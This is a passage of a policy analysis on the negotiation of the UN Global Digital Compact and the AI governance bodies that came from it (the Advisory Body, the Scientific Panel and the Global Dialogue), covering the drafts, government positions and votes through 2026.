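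IT for Change pointed out that Guterres had not said how companies or civil society groups would gain seats at his tripartite forum, whereas the ILO has rules on who nominates workers' and employers' representatives. He had suggested that representative bodies speak for smaller firms to stop large companies from dominating, but the group doubted this would be enough. According to Digital Watch's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), Nandini Chami, one of the five, repeated the criticism at the Kyoto IGF and said that participants' rights and duties and the forum's relationship with the IGF remained unclear.

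Guterres had critics on both sides, and his forum would have satisfied neither. Alexander and the Internet Governance Project feared giving the UN more authority over the digital world, while IT for Change wanted binding international rules.

### Where governments stood

Governments were more reserved than the technical organisations. When Guterres presented the brief, the EU welcomed it as ambitious and supported its attention to AI and data. The EU's ambassador, Skoog, said many of the proposals needed further analysis and that strengthening the IGF, the ITU and UNESCO could help avoid duplication. He did not mention the Digital Cooperation Forum, but his remark about duplication suggested that he saw little need for it.

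The United States gave its views in the written consultation before the brief came out. It called the IGF the "preeminent global body" for bringing all groups together on internet policy and wanted it to be a key forum for continuing discussion of the Compact. It also warned that some recommendations in *Our Common Agenda* were unlikely to win the agreement of all member states.

On 13 April, Cuba said on behalf of the G77 and China that they wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for internet governance (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2023). They complained that governments had never really implemented "enhanced cooperation", a promise in the Tunis Agenda to let all governments take part in international internet policy on an equal footing. But they wanted to discuss this and the future of the IGF at the WSIS review in 2025. In September the G77 leaders said in Havana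 that the Tunis Agenda should guide the Compact, according to Digital Watch's *Havana declaration*.

*China's Positions on Global Digital Governance*, a Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper dated 25 May 2023, called for states to write international rules under UN auspices and jointly manage the internet's basic resources. Guterres had proposed neither, and the paper did not mention the forum he had suggested.

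None of these statements endorsed the forum. In late 2023 Alexander wrote, again for CEPA, that support for it was "non-existent", and the Internet Governance Project also had trouble finding supporters. Both were committed opponents, so their accounts are not conclusive, but the governments' statements are consistent with them. Alexander also claimed that democracies had "joined forces" against the plan, but based this on the Advisory Network's paper, which did not represent the position of the governments the network advised.

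### How the forum disappeared

Eneström and Gatete published their three-page summary, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Issues paper* (2023), on 1 September. They reported "broad consensus" that the IGF should keep its key role in internet governance, and said the Compact should not duplicate existing forums. They left out the Digital Cooperation Forum that Guterres had proposed, but recorded a need for the regular review and follow-up he had wanted it to provide.

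The leaders of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) offered to have the forum review the Compact. On 16 October, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers and chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel, wrote with two colleagues to Guterres and the co-facilitators (Internet Governance Forum, 2023). They proposed setting aside part of each annual IGF meeting for the review, with progress reports from UN agencies and a debate between Guterres and leaders from other sectors. More than 100 national IGFs could also hold their own discussions. They argued that the IGF's existing mandate covered all of this.

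The zero draft of April 2024 kept the IGF, and the Compact that states adopted that September did not create a Digital Cooperation Forum. The General Assembly had renewed the IGF's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, so its future after 2025 was still undecided. At the WSIS review in December 2025, the Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum.

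## From the brief to the Compact and its AI bodies

### The AI Advisory Body

In October 2023, Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence without waiting for member states to create it. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They served in a personal capacity, so a civil servant on the body did not speak for a ministry.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had a narrower task than the one in the brief. It had to analyse how the world governs AI and recommend improvements, rather than track new AI rules continuously. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, less than a year after the body began work. By then its members had received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 detailed consultations with over 500 experts. They presented the report as a majority view that no individual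 member had to endorse in full.

The members' main evidence concerned who takes part in international AI policy. They looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them, but only the G7's seven members could have done so, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The count of countries that had joined none, 118, is more informative because it includes 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group.

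They made seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged
- a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could also share information about serious AI incidents
- an exchange for AI standards, with a register of definitions and ways of measuring AI systems
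- a network of training centres that would share expertise, computing power and data
- a global fund for countries that could not otherwise get access to these resources
- a framework for AI training data, including common standards on where the data come from
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

The dialogue and the standards exchange would do most of what Guterres had wanted from a single body. The panel would add the scientific assessment missing from his design. The members also discussed an international AI agency with powers such as monitoring and enforcement but did not recommend one. They thought the case for it might change if the risks became more acute.

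### The AI text in negotiation

The Advisory Body's final report came too late to shape most of the Compact. The zero draft, issued on 1 April 2024 by Sweden and Rwanda's replacement as co-facilitator, Zambia, already included a scientific panel, a dialogue and a fund. The interim report preceded that draft and had a better chance of influencing it.

In the zero draft, the United Nations co-facilitators proposed an International Scientific Panel on AI that would report every six months and give early warning of dangers when necessary. It would also help develop common definitions and methods of assessment. An annual global dialogue would bring together experts from companies, universities, civil society, the technical community and government AI safety institutes. The Secretary-General would set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies, with a target of $100 million at its launch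 in 2025. The fund would use voluntary contributions to pay for data sets, computing capacity and training.

The first revision, from May 2024, replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group on AI Governance". Only government experts responsible for AI safety and governance would sit on it. Everyone else would contribute from outside, for example through AI for Good, an annual summit run by the ITU. The revision also extended the panel's remit to other emerging technologies, dropped the six-month timetable and the early warnings, and left the fund at $100 million.

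The contact group lasted about six weeks. In the second revision, dated 26 June, the co-facilitators returned to an annual Global Dialogue, according to a copy published by RIPE NCC, the internet address registry for Europe and the Middle East. But this dialogue would bring together member states, with other groups supplying "inputs". The panel would again cover only AI, publish annual reports and have members from a balance of regions. It would no longer have a role in developing definitions and assessment methods. The revision kept the fund but specified no amount. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) describes the wording on the dialogue and the fund as "lighter". However, the revision added that states would promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

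The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the third revision, dated 11 July, no longer included the fund. The co-facilitators instead invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for the General Assembly to consider. They restored companies and civil society as participants in the dialogue, but removed the word "annual" from the descriptions of the dialogue and the panel's reports. They also described the UN's role in AI governance as "important", after calling it "central" in April, "vital" in May and "critical" in June.

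### The broken silence and the Russian amendment

Sweden and Zambia put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected, including the United States and Russia, as did the EU and the G77, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a review by DENIC, the administrator of Germany's .de domain. DENIC gives the deadline as 17 July, but ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), a joint letter from civil society groups, gives it as 3 p.m. in New York on 16 July. The letter's date is probably right because it is more specific. The letter's signatories also complained that the third revision, unlike the earlier ones, was not yet public.

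International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reported that the objections covered 35 paragraphs, including those on principles and objectives. Western governments had concerns about several chapters, including the one on AI, and about proposals for new institutions and processes. Sweden and Zambia planned to resume talks on 19 August and settle the disputed paragraphs one by one with ambassadors.

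The AI text changed only slightly after July. States added "Independent" to the Panel's name and deleted a line suggesting that its work could inform the Global Dialogue. They also specified that any financing would be voluntary and should take account of the Advisory Body's recommendation for a global fund. The Compact's AI chapter mentions the Advisory Body nowhere else.

The last obstacle came on 22 September 2024, the day of adoption. Because the Compact was an annex to the Pact for the Future, a dispute over the Pact could have delayed both. Russia proposed amending the Pact to state that the UN should not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), an article by Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, lists Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria as co-sponsors. The amendment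 did not concern AI in particular.

The Assembly never voted on the amendment itself. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it. Mexico supported the motion, noting that Russia had not raised the proposal during the negotiations. The United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations* records that the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, so the 143 votes show how many states opposed reopening the text and don't measure support for the Compact.

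China abstained on the motion but welcomed the Compact the next day. Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*. Dissociation does not block a text, but signals that a state does not consider itself part of the agreement. CEPA considers the inclusion of human rights law as a core principle a victory for Western governments. However, the zero draft was already "anchored" in that law, so they were defending existing wording.

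### What states adopted

The Compact's operative AI provisions are in paragraphs 55 to 63. In paragraph 55, states set four general aims: to promote scientific understanding of AI, make different approaches to governing it compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. In paragraph 56, they committed to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which would meet alongside existing UN conferences. Paragraph 57 left the details of both to further negotiations.

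Paragraph 58 calls on standards organisations to work together on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights, and paragraph 59 promotes AI systems that respect linguistic and cultural diversity. The last four paragraphs cover capacity-building through partnerships, existing UN programmes, cooperation between developing countries, and investment. This could help a ministry in a poorer country get access to open AI models, training data or computing power, but the text does not guarantee such help or set a budget for it.

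| The brief (2023) | Zero draft (April 2024) | Adopted Compact (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisory body:** states establish a body to review AI rules and recommend ways to make them compatible | No new advisory body; a panel reporting every six months and an annual dialogue | No new advisory body; a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue, with no timetable for either |
| **Alignment research:** states and industry urgently launch a global effort | Absent; the panel would support research partnerships on AI | Absent; a general aim of promoting scientific understanding |
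| **Existential-risk fund:** states consider creating one | Absent; a $100 million fund for AI in development | Absent; a request for voluntary financing options for AI capacity-building |
| **Prohibitions:** states consider banning uses that human rights law cannot justify | Absent; laws on surveillance and encryption to be consistent with international standards | Absent; such laws to comply with international law |
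| **Human rights mechanism:** states commit to establishing one, run by the UN human rights office | The Secretary-General to propose an advisory service | States acknowledge the human rights office's existing efforts to provide advice |

Three of the five proposals had therefore disappeared before governments began negotiating a full text. The research effort on alignment, the existential-risk fund and the bans are all absent from the zero draft and the later drafts. The $100 million fund would have paid for the spread of AI in poorer countries, whereas the fund proposed in the brief was for research on catastrophic dangers.

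A fourth idea, that a minimum share of AI investment should go to governance and alignment, had little effect on the Compact. In the first revision, the co-facilitators encouraged investment in AI "capacity building and governance". They deleted "and governance" in June, and the adopted paragraph covers only capacity-building.

States also confined the whole Compact to "the non-military domain", which ruled out the bans on military uses that Guterres seems to have had in mind.

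The proposed human rights mechanism was gradually weakened during the negotiations. In April, the co-facilitators wanted the Secretary-General to submit a proposal for a new advisory service. In May they supported his call for one, and in June they only took note of the human rights office's existing work. Under the adopted text, the office can give advice on request, within its existing mandate and with voluntary funding. A government can still ask for help with a draft law on facial recognition, for example, but states did not promise that the office would have staff to respond.

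The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's conclusion that the Compact's human rights language became vaguer from draft to draft is true of the advisory service, but not of every provision. The adopted text commits states to human rights due diligence and to "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms", neither of which appeared in the corresponding paragraph of the zero draft.

The foundation is less convincing when it calls the Compact's objectives "quantifiable and measurable". Guterres had wanted measurable actions, but his targets of $100 billion in connectivity pledges and 1 million digital champions were missing even from the zero draft. That draft had other numbers, including a minimum internet speed of 10 megabits per second and basic digital skills for 80 per cent of people. States replaced these with phrases such as "sufficient speeds" and "as many as possible". They kept the goal of connecting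 every school by 2030 and added hospitals to it. They also kept the goal of a 50 per cent increase in the data available for tracking the Sustainable Development Goals.

### The Scientific Panel

Negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica on the details of the two AI bodies began in January 2025. On 26 August the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), again without a vote. It created a Panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish an annual report. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) called the resolution a "timely and substantive step" at a time when governments rarely agreed.

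Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The agreement ended when the Assembly met to appoint them on 12 February 2026 and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank.

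The United States objected to more than the list of names. Its representative called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the US view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel reviews published research and cannot issue rules, so it is hard to argue that it regulates AI. US opposition still matters because several of the leading AI companies are American, and the panel will find it harder to assess their newest systems without their government's support.

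Other governments argued about how the Panel should work. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need science that takes account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed.

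The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, including the state of AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel said governments face a dilemma because they need evidence to govern AI well but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for it to be conclusive.

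Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, went further in the press release, saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through malicious users. His statement brought back into the UN's work on AI a concern similar to the existential risks in the brief, though without the fund Guterres had suggested for studying them.

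*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced the Panel's first thematic brief on 21 September, about the danger of people losing control of AI agents. Negotiators had removed issuing early warnings from the Panel's duties in May 2024, but short reports like this can serve much the same purpose.

### The Global Dialogue and the coming review

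The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the preliminary report. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups attended the two-day meeting, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. In *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Guterres warned AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it. He had made nearly the same complaint in the brief three years earlier.

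The Dialogue resembles the Digital Cooperation Forum that states had declined to create, but deals only with AI. Under the first draft of resolution 79/325, the co-chairs were to write a summary of each meeting, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy. Such a summary does not bind governments, so a state that disagrees with it can ignore it.

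Any binding decisions would need a separate negotiation. While drafting the resolution in 2025, states considered how to begin one. In the third revision, they planned to appoint co-facilitators for consultations on a further resolution on AI governance. In the fourth, from July, they asked the co-facilitators of the Compact's review to lead intergovernmental negotiations, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains.

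That review is due during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The co-facilitators first wanted a review every two years from the 80th session, then a single meeting at the 81st. In June 2024 they settled on the 82nd. The first draft of resolution 79/325 put the Panel and the Dialogue on the agenda of the same meeting. The Panel's first members serve until 11 February 2029, so governments will be able to judge the Panel's work and decide whether to change its mandate while those members are still in office.
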